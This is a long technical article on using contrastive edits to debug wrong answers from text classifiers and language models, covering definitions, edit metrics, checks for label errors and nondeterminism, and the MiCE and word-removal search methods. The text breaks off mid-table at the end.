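# Debugging a text model's wrong answer with contrastive edits

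## What a contrastive edit is and what it explains

A contrastive edit is a small change to a text that makes a machine-learning model switch from its original answer to another one chosen beforehand. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use these edits to explain single predictions. Developers use them to investigate wrong answers. An edit that makes the model give the right answer points to words the error may depend on.

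An invented example shows the idea. Suppose a developer runs a classifier, which sorts film reviews into positive and negative, on this review:

> I dreaded this film for weeks and then laughed from start to finish.

The classifier answers "negative", although the review is plainly favourable. The developer changes one word and runs the classifier again:

> I awaited this film for weeks and then laughed from start to finish.

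This time the classifier outputs "positive". The developer can now check whether the word "dreaded" pulls this classifier towards "negative" more strongly than the rest of the sentence can offset.

Four terms describe the parts of this exercise. The *predictor* is the model whose answer the developer wants to explain, here the classifier. The *editor* rewrites the input. Here it is the developer, but it can also be a program or a second model. The *gold label* is the answer that the dataset records as correct, here "positive". It may be wrong, since people make labeling mistakes. The *contrast label* is the answer that the edit should produce. For a wrong prediction, it is usually the gold label, because the developer wants to know why the model gave its answer instead of the right one.

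Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let f be the predictor and x = (x₁, …, x_N) an input of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The predictor's original answer is f(x) = y_p. An edit e turns x into a new sequence e(x) = (x′₁, …, x′_M), and the edit is contrastive if

f(e(x)) = y_c, where y_c ≠ y_p.

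M and N can differ, so the editor may insert and delete words as well as replace them. The formula does not include the gold label or require y_c to be the correct answer for the edited text. If the developer had written "I awaited this film for weeks and then yawned from start to finish" and the classifier had answered "positive", that edit would be contrastive too, even though the new review is unfavourable.

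Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, add two requirements. The edited text must be the same kind of text as the original (a film review must remain a film review), and the predictor's probability for the new label must exceed a threshold, which they set at 0.5 in most of their experiments. The threshold matters most when there are many labels. With six possible topics, the most probable label can have a probability only just above one sixth, and a developer may not want to base an explanation on so narrow a lead.

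### Why this answer rather than that one

The contrast label is part of the question, so a different contrast label calls for a different explanation. Ross and colleagues illustrate this with a question adapted from a dataset of commonsense puzzles: "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?" The answer is "the drawer" rather than "the bed" because pillow cases on the bed are in use. That does not explain why the answer is not "the laundry hamper". Pillow cases in the hamper are not in use either, but the word "clean" rules the hamper out.

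Each of these explanations has a matching edit. Deleting "not" gives a question whose answer is the bed, and replacing "clean" with "dirty" gives one whose answer is the hamper. Each edit changes one word out of thirteen. A developer who asks only "why the drawer?" hasn't specified which edit would answer the question.

The point comes from philosophy. Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, observed that a drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while a failure to build up food reserves may explain why the famine struck India rather than another country. Lipton called the event that happened the *fact* and the alternative that did not happen the *foil*. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, brought this work and its terms to computer scientists. Miller also reported that people tend to ask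 for explanations of events they find abnormal or unexpected. A model's error fits that description, and it usually has an obvious foil, the right answer.

People often leave the foil unstated, though, so an explanation can address the wrong one. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of Elmo, who drank water "because he was thirsty". This explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he chose water over tea.

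Lipton also described the ideal experiment for answering a contrastive question. It would compare the case in which the event happened with the same case in a nearby possible world in which it did not. Nobody can do this for a famine, so investigators use a similar country or a similar year instead. A developer can come much closer with a text model, because the predictor will process the same review with one word changed and everything else fixed. However, one difficulty Lipton discusses still applies: asking what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different is vague, since many earlier changes could have led to the other outcome. Similarly, many edits may turn "negative" into "positive", and the question alone does not single out one of them.

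Researchers working on classifiers reached a similar idea from the practical side. According to Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, the first explanations of this kind for classification decisions concerned documents. Two of that team, Martens and Provost, had published them in 2014 in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, a study of a system for keeping advertisements off objectionable web pages. They explained a decision with a set of words on the page. Removing the whole set changes the class, but removing only some of the words does not. For one page classed as adult content, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" seemed out of place until Martens and Provost realised that adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm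 their age.

Martens and Provost set aside the reverse question of why a page had *not* received a certain class. They wrote that the page usually contained none of the countless combinations of evidence that would have sufficed. Deleting words is a poor way to answer this question, which developers face whenever a model overlooks something.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) applied the idea to decisions about people in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of how the score would differ if some variables had specified new values and all the others stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. They remarked that the method of Martens and Provost did not easily extend to adding words. Ross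 and colleagues addressed this limitation for text with MiCE, a program that can insert and replace text as well as delete it, and that edits toward a label chosen in advance.

Because of this history, many papers call contrastive edits *counterfactual explanations*, though the two terms do not always mean the same thing. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) treats them as distinct when a model chooses among many classes and as hard to tell apart when there are only two. The film-review classifier has only two classes, so any edit that changes its answer from "negative" must change it to "positive". When a model has four answers to choose from, an edit that changes a wrong answer may produce another wrong one, which leaves the developer's question unanswered.

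### Measuring an edit

Four measures recur in this literature, under varying names. The *flip rate* is the share of attempted edits that produce the contrast label when the developer runs the predictor again. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which collects 66 studies, calls the underlying property validity, and some papers call it faithfulness. The flip rate is calculated for an editor over many inputs, since a single edit either flips the answer or does not. It is a poor measure of how informative the edits are. An editor that replaced every review with "I loved it" when the contrast label was "positive" and "I hated it" when it was "negative" would probably score close to 100%.

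*Edit size* guards against that. It is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original into the edited text, divided by the number of words in the original. Other names for it are minimality and proximity. The invented review has thirteen words and the developer substituted one, so

edit size = 1 / 13 ≈ 0.08.

The measure counts changed words, regardless of their meaning. In one example, Gilo and Markovitch's program replaced "dull" with "entertaining" in "this beautifully animated epic is never dull". This changes one word in seven, an edit size of about 0.14, and turns praise into a complaint. Replacing "dreaded" with "awaited" is also a single substitution, but the review stays favourable. Gilo and Markovitch therefore let the user choose another distance, such as one that compares the two texts' meanings or grammatical structures, which may change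 which edit counts as the smallest.

An edit is *irreducible* if no smaller part of it is enough to change the answer. Suppose the developer had replaced "dreaded" with "awaited" and also "laughed" with "chuckled". If the first replacement changes the answer by itself, the two-word edit is reducible, and the second replacement is unnecessary and misleading. Martens and Provost included this condition in their definition. They distinguished it from being the shortest possible explanation, because a smaller set of other words may also change the answer. An edit made of ten separate changes has 1,022 smaller combinations, and a full check of irreducibility has to run the predictor on each one. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation in their search kept them from finding edits that are minimal in this strict sense.

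*Fluency* is how closely the edited text resembles natural text of the same kind. Suppose the developer had just deleted "dreaded". The result, "I this film for weeks and then laughed from start to finish", might well have flipped the answer, but the broken grammar could be the cause, since the classifier's training data may have contained no such sentences. Ross and colleagues measure fluency with a separate language model. They hide each token of a text in turn, record how badly the model predicts it, and average these errors. They then divide the edited text's average by the original's to get a ratio that should be near 1. Gilo and Markovitch discard any candidate whose ratio exceeds 1.5. A good ratio shows only that the wording is about as predictable as before, so a fluent edit can still describe something absurd.

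Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with numbers. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades and searched for the nearest change that would give an average prediction. In one case the search returned an earlier grade average of −1.6, which no student can have, because their distance measure ignored how widely each variable ranges. Once they rescaled it, the proposed averages stayed between 2.6 and 3.5. They concluded that a counterfactual should describe a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as closeness. For text, the nearest equivalent of this requirement is that the edited text be fluent.

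### Highlights, adversarial examples and contrast sets

Contrastive edits are easy to confuse with the results of other techniques that pick out or alter words in an input. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) lists highlighted words, adversarial examples and counterfactuals as separate kinds of explanation because each answers a different question.

A highlight marks the words in the input that weighed most in the prediction. On the invented review, it might mark "dreaded" strongly and "weeks" faintly. It can only mark words already in the text, so it cannot show that "awaited" would have produced the other answer. A list of weights also doesn't show which combination of words would have to change to change the answer, an objection Martens and Provost raised to such lists for long documents. Most highlights also don't specify a foil. Jacovi and Goldberg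 devised highlights for a chosen foil, but these still mark only existing words.

Adversarial examples are harder to separate from contrastive edits. To build an adversarial example, someone starts from an input that the predictor gets right and looks for a small change that makes the predictor wrong without changing the true answer. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that DeepFool, a method for attacking image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that alters the classification, and they called this "a counterfactual by a different name". That seems correct as a description of the search, but an adversarial change must also make the predictor wrong. A contrastive edit only has to produce the contrast label, whether or not that label is right for the new text. The edit from "dreaded" to "awaited" keeps the true answer the same, as an adversarial change would, but it changes the predictor's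 answer from wrong to right.

In a contrast set, however, people alter test items slightly so that a different answer becomes correct, and a developer then checks whether the predictor gives the new answer. "I dreaded this film for weeks and then yawned from start to finish" would suit a contrast set, since the right answer is now "negative". The classifier in the example called the original negative and would probably call this version negative too, so the change would not be a contrastive edit for that classifier.

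Ross and colleagues compared human edits with those of their program, MiCE, on 76 film reviews from a contrast set that Gardner and colleagues had published in 2020. They kept only reviews for which the human edit had also changed their predictor's answer. The edits were similar in size, averaging 0.149 for the human edits and 0.179 for MiCE, but MiCE altered only about 30% of the original tokens that people had altered. Ross and colleagues did not count this against MiCE, because it is designed to change the predictor's answer, while the people were trying to change the review's meaning.

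### What a verified flip establishes

To verify a flip, the developer runs the same predictor with the same settings on both texts and records both answers. If the predictor always gives the same answer to the same text, a verified flip shows that the edit changed this predictor's answer for this text. But in the invented example, the edit both removed "dreaded" and added "awaited", and the flip alone cannot show which change corrected the answer.

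A contrastive edit also doesn't show how the predictor arrived at either answer. Wachter and colleagues stated that a counterfactual describes how a decision depends on facts outside the model, without revealing the model's internal logic. They saw this as an advantage for a loan applicant, who needs to know what to change and doesn't need millions of internal values. A developer who wants to repair the model will usually need more, and a single edit can mislead in several ways.

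If changing a feature changes the answer, the answer depended on that feature in that case, but the edit doesn't show whether the features it left alone mattered. In the law-school data, the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues found for Black students changed the students' race, while those for white students did not, even though the same network scored both groups. Someone who looked only at the white students' explanations could have concluded that the network ignored race.

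## Confirming that the answer is wrong and repeatable

A contrastive edit is only worth looking for if the model's answer is wrong and repeatable. Sometimes the dataset's label is wrong instead, and sometimes the model answers correctly when it is run again. A developer who doesn't check for both can end up with a convincing explanation of a problem that does not exist.

### Checking the gold label

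Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, give an example of a correct answer that a dataset counts as wrong. The task was to decide whether a sentence agrees with a source text. The source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's nominee for president in 2016, and the sentence was "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset labelled the sentence "inconsistent", but a group of language models answered "consistent" with a probability of 0.98, and two human experts agreed with the models.

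Suppose a developer trusts the label and looks for an edit that makes the predictor answer "inconsistent". Changing "2016" to "2012" in the sentence would probably work. The edit changes one word out of six, reads naturally and has no unnecessary parts. The developer might then wrongly conclude that the predictor relies too heavily on matching years. Training it to ignore the years would make it worse, because the task requires comparing them.

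Label errors are common enough to justify checking the label in every case. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used datasets, three of them text. An algorithm flagged labels to which a trained model assigned low probability. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged item, or each item in a random sample of those flagged in the largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it. The estimated error rates were 1.09% for a set of newsgroup posts, 2.90% for IMDB film reviews and 3.90% for Amazon reviews.

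Even these low rates matter, because a developer looks only at items where the predictor and the label disagree, and label errors are concentrated there. Suppose 29 labels in 1,000 are wrong, and a two-class predictor gives the true answer 95% of the time regardless of the label. It will disagree with about 28 of the wrong labels and make about 49 real mistakes on the other items, so more than a third of its apparent errors are label errors.

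More recent audits have often found higher rates. Nahum and colleagues found wrong labels on 6.2% to 21.2% of the items they sampled from four datasets. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, corrected 17 of 275 labels in part of FOLIO, a set of logical reasoning problems. (They give this as 8.4%, but 17 of 275 is 6.2%.) Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked parts of fifteen older benchmarks. Bad labels or bad questions accounted for 77% to 91% of the models' apparent errors on three reading-comprehension sets but only 10% on a set of pronoun puzzles, so the share in one dataset is a poor guide to the share in another. A worker had created one of the bad questions, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", by replacing "is" with "isn't" in an older question to make it unanswerable.

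The program that scores the answers can also be at fault. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had been marked wrong. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the model was at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. In one of the others, the scoring program gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6·P/18. Rerunning the model will not expose this kind of mistake, because a right answer that is rejected every time looks the same as a repeatable error.

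An easy first step is to ask several other models the same question. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks to test whether stronger models were more or less likely than weaker ones to match each item's recorded answer. Of the 200 items that this test ranked as most likely to be mislabeled, 95% were judged to be mislabeled, though another language model, GPT-5.4, made most of these judgments. Counting disagreements among the ten strongest models did almost as well, at 91.5%.

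Cruder filters raise many false alarms. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of cybersecurity questions that flagged every question on which at least half the models chose the same "wrong" answer. An automated checker examined 998 of these questions and judged the label wrong in 23.8% and correct in 65.4%. Some of the false alarms probably arise because the filter counts weak models equally with strong ones, and weak models can share a misconception. Even unusually broad agreement does not establish that the label is wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports 94 medical exam questions that all twelve models missed and on which at least eight chose the same alternative. A language model auditing these questions rejected the official answer in 59 of them, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend that answer, agreed with the rejection.

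An unflagged label can also be wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that the technique Northcutt and colleagues used found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels in a collection of scanned documents. The model that produced the flags had learned from the same faulty labels and was confident in them. Northcutt and colleagues present their overall average of 3.3% wrong labels as a lower bound.

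People ultimately have to read the item. Nahum and colleagues gave their experts the disputed items in shuffled order and hid both the original labels and the models' answers. The two experts worked separately and then discussed their disagreements. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to write a reason for each label and later to judge whether each reason was valid. This separates mistakes from items on which careful readers can reasonably differ. The distinction matters for film reviews, because of the 725 IMDB labels that Northcutt and colleagues counted as errors, a majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173, and the rest produced no majority. If there are good reasons for both labels, the developer has no clear error to debug and should set the case aside.

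### Freezing the case

Once the label has passed this check, the developer saves everything needed to run the predictor on the same input again. For a small classifier, that means the text, the exact version of the model and the code that prepares the text. For a language model, it also means the full prompt, including any instructions the user does not see, and the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. The developer should keep the complete reply as well as the answer extracted from it, in case the extraction caused the error.

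Some systems search for documents and add them to the prompt. If the search runs again on an edited question, it may return different documents, and then the developer can't tell whether the new wording or the new documents changed the answer. Saving the original documents and reusing them with the edited question avoids this problem.

A company that hosts a model may also change the system behind it. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI provides a seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable, and a "system_fingerprint" that helps users track changes to the system. If the fingerprint differs between two sets of runs, a difference in the answers may come from a system change rather than the edit.

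Answer probabilities are worth saving where the predictor supplies them. The useful figure is the margin between the two answers in question:

margin = p(original answer) − p(contrast label).

Suppose the film-review classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.52 and "positive" 0.48. The margin between them is 0.04, so the review lies close to the *decision boundary*, which separates inputs that receive one answer from inputs that receive another. Many trivial changes might reverse the answer, so an edit that does may reveal little. With probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, the margin is 0.94, and a one-word edit that reverses the answer has a much larger effect and deserves more attention. A wide margin doesn't mean that many words would have to change, though, because a single word may be responsible for most of it.

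The margin is also a clue to whether the answer will repeat. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four language models repeatedly on identical prompts and recorded the probability of each token. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. An answer with a probability of 0.52 may therefore change without any edit to the prompt. The margin is most useful for judging repeatability when the answer is the first thing the model writes. If the model reasons at length first, it may reach different conclusions in different runs and still give each one a probability near 1 when stating it.

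### Why temperature zero is not enough

Developers often try to remove the variation by setting the *temperature* to zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. The same prompt should then always give the same text, but in practice it often does not.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes differences between runs of the same prompt mainly to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it is added to so large a number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. The number of other users can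 therefore change a model's probabilities slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one comes first, and the rest of the text then follows from a different word.

The lab sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 texts were the same. In a separate test, the fix slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42. Only developers who control the software that runs the model can use it.

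Differences in wording between runs may be harmless, but the answer can change too. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) reports that accuracy varied across 20 identical runs on a set of multiple-choice questions in college mathematics, even with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed.

### Measuring the error as a rate

When a predictor gives different answers to the same text, comparing one run before an edit with one run after it shows very little about the edit's effect. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) illustrate this in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* with GPT-2, an early language model. They ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times and used a second program to score the sentiment of each story. Most stories scored as negative, but some as positive.

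Running each prompt once is not enough to tell whether deleting "horrible" changed the story's sentiment. Even if the original prompt gives a grim story and the shortened one a cheerful story, the original might have produced a cheerful story on its next run. Goethals and colleagues ran the shortened prompt 100 times as well. The average sentiment rose from below zero to above it, although many of the stories were still negative.

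Whether that counts as a flip depends on the score and the threshold. Deleting "horrible" is enough if the goal is an average above zero, but not if very negative stories should almost never appear. Goethals and colleagues leave this choice to the user and vary it in their own case studies. For toxic language, they measured the share of toxic replies in 100 runs, because the failure that matters there is often rare. A failure that occurs 4% of the time will not appear in about two thirds of ten-run samples. For political leaning, they used ten runs per prompt and looked for edits that brought the number of right-leaning replies below five. Ten runs give a rough estimate, since a prompt that gets right-leaning replies 60% of the time will get fewer than five in about one sample in six, even without an edit.

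The developer has to choose the score and threshold before seeing the results. Otherwise they can too easily find some score on which the edit appears to have worked. For a wrong answer, the simplest score is the share of runs that give it, and the threshold might be one run in ten.

Suppose a language model replaces the film-review classifier. It labels the "dreaded" review negative in 9 of 10 runs, and in 4 of 10 after the developer changes "dreaded" to "awaited". That misses the threshold of one in ten but still looks like a large improvement.

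Fisher's exact test shows how surprising the gap would be if the edit had made no difference. The 20 runs contain 13 wrong answers. If the edit did nothing, those 13 could have fallen anywhere among the 20 runs, and there are 184,756 ways to choose which ten runs came before the edit. In 5,291 of them, the first ten runs contain at least nine wrong answers. In another 5,291, they contain four or fewer, which is an equally large gap in the other direction. So the two-sided p-value is

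p = (5,291 + 5,291) / 184,756 ≈ 0.057.

An edit with no effect would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time, which is just above the conventional 5% cut-off. Ten runs per text are too few to tell whether the edit had an effect. If 20 runs of each text gave the same proportions, with 18 wrong answers for one text and 8 for the other, that probability would fall to about 0.2%.

The calculation also assumes that the developer tried only one edit. In practice, developers and search programs try many and keep the best. Suppose the model's true error rate on the review is 65%, and the developer tries a dozen edits that have no effect whatever. Each has about a 9% chance of giving four or fewer wrong answers in ten runs. The chance that at least one of them does so is

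1 − (1 − 0.095)¹² ≈ 0.70.

The developer would then be more likely than not to find an edit that seems to work. The count for the original text, 9 out of 10, may also overstate how often the model gets this review wrong, because the developer picked the review after the model had got it wrong.

The remedy is to use the first runs only to choose the winning edit and then discard their counts. The developer then sets a new number of runs in advance and collects new answers for both the original text and the winning edit. On a hosted service, alternating between the two texts helps because a change in the system then affects both equally.

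### Choosing the contrast label and the editable text

The contrast label should be the gold label as corrected by the checks above. If there are more than two possible answers, the score should count right answers, not just the disappearance of the original wrong one. Suppose a model labels a science news story "business" in six runs out of ten, "politics" in three, and "science" in one. An edit that turns every "business" into "politics" removes the most common mistake without making the model right any more often. For free-text answers, the developer also has to decide which wordings count as right. Vendrow and colleagues mention a case where the recorded solution was "5" and a model could answer "five".

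The last decision is which parts of the input the editor may change. Goethals and colleagues note that the units can be words, sentences, whole documents or sections of a company policy. The choice should depend on what the developer wants to learn. If the prompt contains a review and the instruction to label it, an editor that can change everything could add "always answer positive" to the instruction. That would produce the contrast label without explaining anything about the review, so the instruction should stay fixed. A developer who suspects a retrieved document should keep the question fixed and allow changes only to the documents.

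## Finding an edit by automatic search

A developer can look for a contrastive edit by hand, changing a word and rerunning the predictor until the answer changes. This may work for a thirteen-word review, but a page of text has far too many combinations to try, and people are likely to try the words they already suspect. A search program proposes changes, runs the predictor on each edited text and keeps the changes that move the answer towards the contrast label. Some programs write new text into the input, while others only remove or hide existing text.

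### Masking and refilling text with MiCE

Ross and colleagues' program, MiCE, hides parts of the input and has an editor fill the gaps. The editor is T5, a language model trained to restore missing text. Without further training, T5 fills a gap with whatever suits the surrounding words, which may be close to the original wording. Ross and colleagues therefore train it to take a label into account as well.

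For this they use the predictor's own training texts. In each text, they rank the tokens by how strongly the predictor's score for the label depends on them. A neural network represents each token as a list of numbers, and the *gradient* is the rate at which the score would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. If z is the score for the label and E_{i,d} is the d-th number representing token i, then

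importance(i) = Σ_d |∂z / ∂E_{i,d}|.

T5 is trained to restore the highest-ranked tokens after they have been masked, with the label placed in front of the remaining text. The masked share varies at random between 20% and 55%. In a favourable review, the masked tokens will often be words such as "excellent", so T5 learns which words tend to go with "positive". The label can be the gold label or the predictor's own answer. The second option is useful for someone who has texts but no gold labels.

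To produce an edit, MiCE masks part of the input and puts the contrast label in front. For the film review, the editor might receive something like this:

> positive: I ____ this ____ for weeks and then ____ from start to ____.

The search goes through these steps:

1. Rank the tokens by gradient and mask a share of them, at most 55%.
2. Have the editor fill the gaps 15 times, choosing words partly at random so that the results differ.
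3. Run the predictor on all 15 results.
4. Raise or lower the masked share and repeat, for four shares in all.
5. Stop if any result receives the contrast label. Otherwise, keep the three texts to which the predictor gives the highest probability of the contrast label, and start a new round from each of them. The search allows three rounds.

Keeping several promising candidates from round to round is called *beam search*. Step 4 is a *binary search*, which normally starts in the middle of the range, here at 27.5%. If one of the fillings produces the contrast label, the search tries 13.75% to see whether less masking is enough. If none does, it tries 41.25%. Each step halves the remaining range, so after four steps it is about 3.4 percentage points wide.

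Binary search reliably finds the smallest value that works only if every larger value works too. Masking doesn't meet this condition, because the fillings are partly random. Suppose each filling with 27.5% of the text masked has a 5% chance of changing the answer. All 15 will fail with probability 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46. If they do, the search moves up to 41.25%, even though a smaller share could have worked.

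The ranking can also make an edit larger than necessary. If "laughed" ranks above "dreaded", MiCE cannot mask "dreaded" without masking "laughed" too. The editor may put "laughed" back, but if it writes "smiled" instead, the edit includes a change that may have no effect on the model's answer. MiCE does not undo the changes one by one to check which ones are needed.

One of Ross and colleagues' examples probably includes an unnecessary change. In a letter, Linda promises to meet Ann at the train station, and the predictor answers that Ann will travel to Linda's home by train. To get the answer "on foot", MiCE replaced "the train station" with "your home on foot". It also changed "Our town is small" to "Our house is small", although the size of the house has no obvious bearing on how Ann travels. A developer could restore "town" and rerun the predictor to find out whether that change mattered.

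### How well MiCE worked

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE in 2020 on three tasks: judging whether IMDB film reviews were positive or negative, sorting newsgroup posts into six topics, and answering multiple-choice questions about short passages from the RACE dataset. The three predictors, all built on the language model RoBERTa-large, had accuracies of 95.9%, 85.3% and 84%, respectively. For the reading questions, the editor could change only the passage, not the question or the answers.

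The table gives the flip rate and then the mean edit size for the full program and two weakened versions. In all three, any labels used in training came from the predictor.

| Version | IMDB | Newsgroups | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 100%; 0.173 | 99.2%; 0.261 | 91.5%; 0.331 |
| Random masking while training the editor | 100%; 0.257 | 96.8%; 0.378 | 79.9%; 0.440 |
| No extra training for the editor | 99.5%; 0.360 | 94.1%; 0.418 | not tested |

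Much of the high flip rate comes from the amount of searching. On IMDB, an editor with no extra training still changed the answer 99.5% of the time, but its edits were more than twice as large as the trained editor's. Ross and colleagues suggest that with so many candidates, one is likely to change the answer even without the extra training, and that training lets the search succeed with less masking.

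A separate test on IMDB measured the effect of giving the editor labels. The mean edit size was 0.369 without labels, 0.362 with labels only during the search, 0.327 with labels only in training, and 0.173 with labels in both. The editor evidently has to learn what a label means in training before the contrast label helps much during the search.

Even the best of these averages is far larger than a one-word edit. The IMDB reviews averaged about 230 tokens, so an edit size of 0.173 means roughly thirty or forty words changed. An edit that large leaves a developer with many possible causes to consider. But with an editor trained on gold labels, 902 of the 5,000 reviews needed changes to at most 5% of their words.

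The flip rates may somewhat overstate how well MiCE would work for debugging. Ross and colleagues always used the predictor's second most probable answer as the contrast label, which is probably the easiest one to reach. That is the only option with two classes, but with six topics or four possible answers, the gold label may rank last when the predictor badly misjudges a text. They did not measure how often MiCE succeeds in such cases.

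The newsgroup edits could be strange. MiCE had to edit a post about baseball stadiums so that the predictor's label changed from "rec", for recreation, to "alt". The dataset's only "alt" newsgroup is about atheism, so the edited post said that "The New York Football Atheists had moved to MetLife Stadium". The sentence is grammatical, and the newsgroup edits had an average fluency ratio of 0.968, close to the ideal of 1. The edit is still useful because it shows that the predictor associates "alt" with atheists even in a post about sport.

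Heavy masking also caused trouble. T5 was trained to fill gaps in texts with about 15% of the tokens missing, but MiCE allows up to 55%. After about 28 gaps, T5's output often broke down, for example by filling the gaps out of order. Ross and colleagues merged neighbouring gaps to reduce their number. When the output still broke down, they kept the usable part, restored the original words elsewhere and tried again from the best results.

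The search is expensive. Each round after the first starts from three texts, tries four masked shares for each and fills the gaps 15 times at each share:

3 × 4 × 15 = 180 candidates.

The editor writes each candidate and the predictor processes it, so each candidate takes two model calls. The first round starts from a single text and needs 60 candidates, and the next two rounds need at most 180 each, for a total of at most 420. Gilo and Markovitch estimated about 1,080 calls, but they counted the first round as if it were as large as the later ones. Correcting for that gives about 840.

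Ross and colleagues report that MiCE takes an average of about 15 seconds to edit an IMDB review, plus 16.5 seconds to measure fluency. At that pace, processing 5,000 reviews one at a time takes almost 44 hours. Fifteen seconds is acceptable for debugging one wrong answer, but training the editor takes longer. MiCE also needs the predictor's gradients, which companies that host language models generally do not provide.

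### Removing or hiding parts of the input

Removing words is simpler, since it requires neither an editor nor gradients. Martens and Provost used this approach in 2014 to explain how a model had classified a document. Ramon and colleagues describe the search and show why it cannot try every combination. Their example is a model that predicts a person's gender from the films they have watched, but the same method applies to the words in a document.

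The model predicted that one user, who had watched 34 films, was male. Changing this prediction required removing at least six films. A complete search tests each film alone, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on. There are m! / ((m − k)! k!) ways to choose k films from m, so 34 films give 1,344,904 sets of six and 1,676,115 sets of up to six. Ramon and colleagues' search took 117 minutes. For a user with 151 films, the program ran out of memory after testing sets of four.

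Martens and Provost's search takes a shortcut. It removes each word separately and records how far the predictor's score moves towards the other class. If no single removal changes the answer, the program takes the one that moved the score furthest and tries adding each remaining word to it. It then extends the best set found so far, until the answer changes or the search reaches a limit. For 34 films and an explanation of six, this requires only

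34 + 33 + 32 + 31 + 30 + 29 = 189 tests,

provided the program never has to go back to a smaller set.

For a linear model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, this shortcut finds the smallest possible set. It has no such guarantee for more complicated models, and Ramon and colleagues found that the search failed altogether for some of them. This could happen if, for example, a classifier answers "negative" whenever a review contains "dreadful" or "tedious", and a long review contains both. Removing either word alone changes nothing, so the scores don't guide the program toward removing both.

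Ramon and colleagues also tested a method that scores 5,000 versions of an input with random words missing, fits a linear model to the scores, and then removes words in order of their weight in that model until the answer changes. It was usually slower than Martens and Provost's search, but its running time varied less from case to case. Because the versions are random, a second run can give a different explanation.

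Goethals and colleagues adapted the removal of words to language models in 2026. Their algorithm, PCE-1, scores each version of a prompt over repeated runs, since the model may respond differently each time. It replaces words with underscores instead of deleting them:

> I ____ this film for weeks and then laughed from start to finish.

The underscores tell the model that something is there but hidden. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

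1. Run the original prompt several times and calculate a score, such as the share of toxic replies. If the score is not above the chosen threshold, stop, because there is nothing to explain.
2. Hide each word separately and calculate the score again, with the same number of runs.
3. Accept every word that brings the score below the threshold when hidden alone.
4. Combine the remaining words into pairs, then larger sets. Within each size, start with the words that scored lowest individually.
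5. When a set brings the score below the threshold, accept it and discard all larger sets that contain it.
6. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

The algorithm tests small sets first, so the explanations it returns should be irreducible. But with only ten runs per set, a word that is enough on its own might narrowly miss the threshold by chance, and the algorithm might then accept a pair that includes it.

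Goethals and colleagues applied PCE-1 to two small language models, Llama 3.1-8B and OLMo 2 1B. In their case studies, they looked for the parts of a prompt that led to right-leaning news stories, toxic text or stories with negative sentiment. In the sentiment study, the algorithm hid whole sentences because the prompts were long. For each model, the table gives the average number of explanations per prompt, followed by their average length in words or sentences.

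| Case study | Hidden unit | Runs per version | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning stories | word | 10 | 3.06; 1.12 | 4.77; 1.04 |
| Toxic text | word | 100 | 5.00; 1.08 | 4.43; 1.15 |
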